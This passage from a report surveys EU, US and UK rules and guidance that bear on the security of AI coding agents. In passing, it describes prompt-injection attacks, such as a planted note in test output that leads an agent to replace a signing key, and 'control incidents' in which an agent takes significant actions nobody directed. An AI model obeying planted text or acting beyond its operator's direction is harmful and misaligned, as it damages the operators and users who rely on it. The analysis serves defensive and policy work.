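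According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, adds that open-source stewards, the organisations that support open-source projects, must also report when they are involved in a product's development. The reports go to national response teams and ENISA, and manufacturers must separately inform affected users.

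Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to its text on EUR-Lex. Products already on the market by then will have to meet them only after a "substantial modification", though the reporting duties apply to those products too. An agent that receives several updates a week may soon be substantially modified, depending on what the updates change.

The security requirements, excerpted by the standards body Danish Standards, include secure default settings. Where applicable, products must install security updates automatically, with an easy way to opt out. They must also notify users of available updates and let them postpone those updates temporarily. These requirements would give legal force to part of the demands for notice and a freeze, but they wouldn't entitle an operator to read a system prompt or to be told about every change to one.

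The same list requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Read literally, this could rule out every current coding agent, because everyone in the field knows that prompt injection can work. Regulators will more likely apply it to specific flaws with a known fix, such as an agent's failure to check plugin pins. If they do, a vendor could comply with the Act and still sell an agent that is vulnerable to prompt injection.

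A manufacturer that breaks the main security or reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that misleads the authorities in reply to a request can be fined up to €5 million or 1% of turnover, so its statements to a regulator are somewhat stronger evidence than its advertisements. The authorities must protect any trade secrets they receive, including source code. Open-source stewards are exempt from fines, and small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

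According to EUR-Lex, the Act also protects the hobbyist and the hospital in different ways. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions when a breach harms consumers, which could help the hobbyist. Authorities must act against a product that complies with the Act but still poses a significant cybersecurity risk, if it also endangers matters such as people's health or the services of "essential entities", which would normally include a large hospital.

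The EU's AI Act adds less for the operator of a coding agent. The law already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The duty to disclose when people are interacting with AI took effect on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), but a developer who opens Claude Code already knows they are interacting with AI.

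Stricter duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight apply to eight categories of high-risk use. Mills gives their new deadline as 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. A coding agent doesn't become high-risk just because a hospital uses it, but a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first would be high-risk.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the inquiry began in the summer of 2026 and that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in October. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the subpoenas run to 50 pages for each company and seek documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing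 and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

The companies have to respond to these demands, but an investigation isn't a finding that they broke the law, and it gives operators no new right to information. It is relevant to assurance because the FTC can punish deception. A vendor could face a case for publishing false robustness figures, though it may be within the law if it publishes none.

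### What official bodies advise

Advisory guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre puts much of the responsibility on whoever designs and runs the system. In it, David C tells security teams to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain whatever products they buy. He recommends limits enforced by ordinary code, and logs that may include the model's full input, output and tool use. He links these steps to a technical specification on AI security from ETSI, a European standards organisation.

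He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule works well for an assistant that summarises strangers' emails, but in the failing-tests example it would block the repair along with the attack, as simple labelling does.

American guidance on agents is also voluntary, and much of it is unfinished. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which aims to encourage industry-led technical standards. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. The public can comment on the draft until 18 December.

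NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including securing the systems that monitor agents, retaining evidence after an incident and coordinating with the people affected. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. Replacing a signing key could count if the agent did it on its own initiative, but not if a planted note in the test output prompted it, even though the damage would be the same. An American hospital that wants its vendor to report successful prompt injections would therefore be wise to put that duty in the contract.
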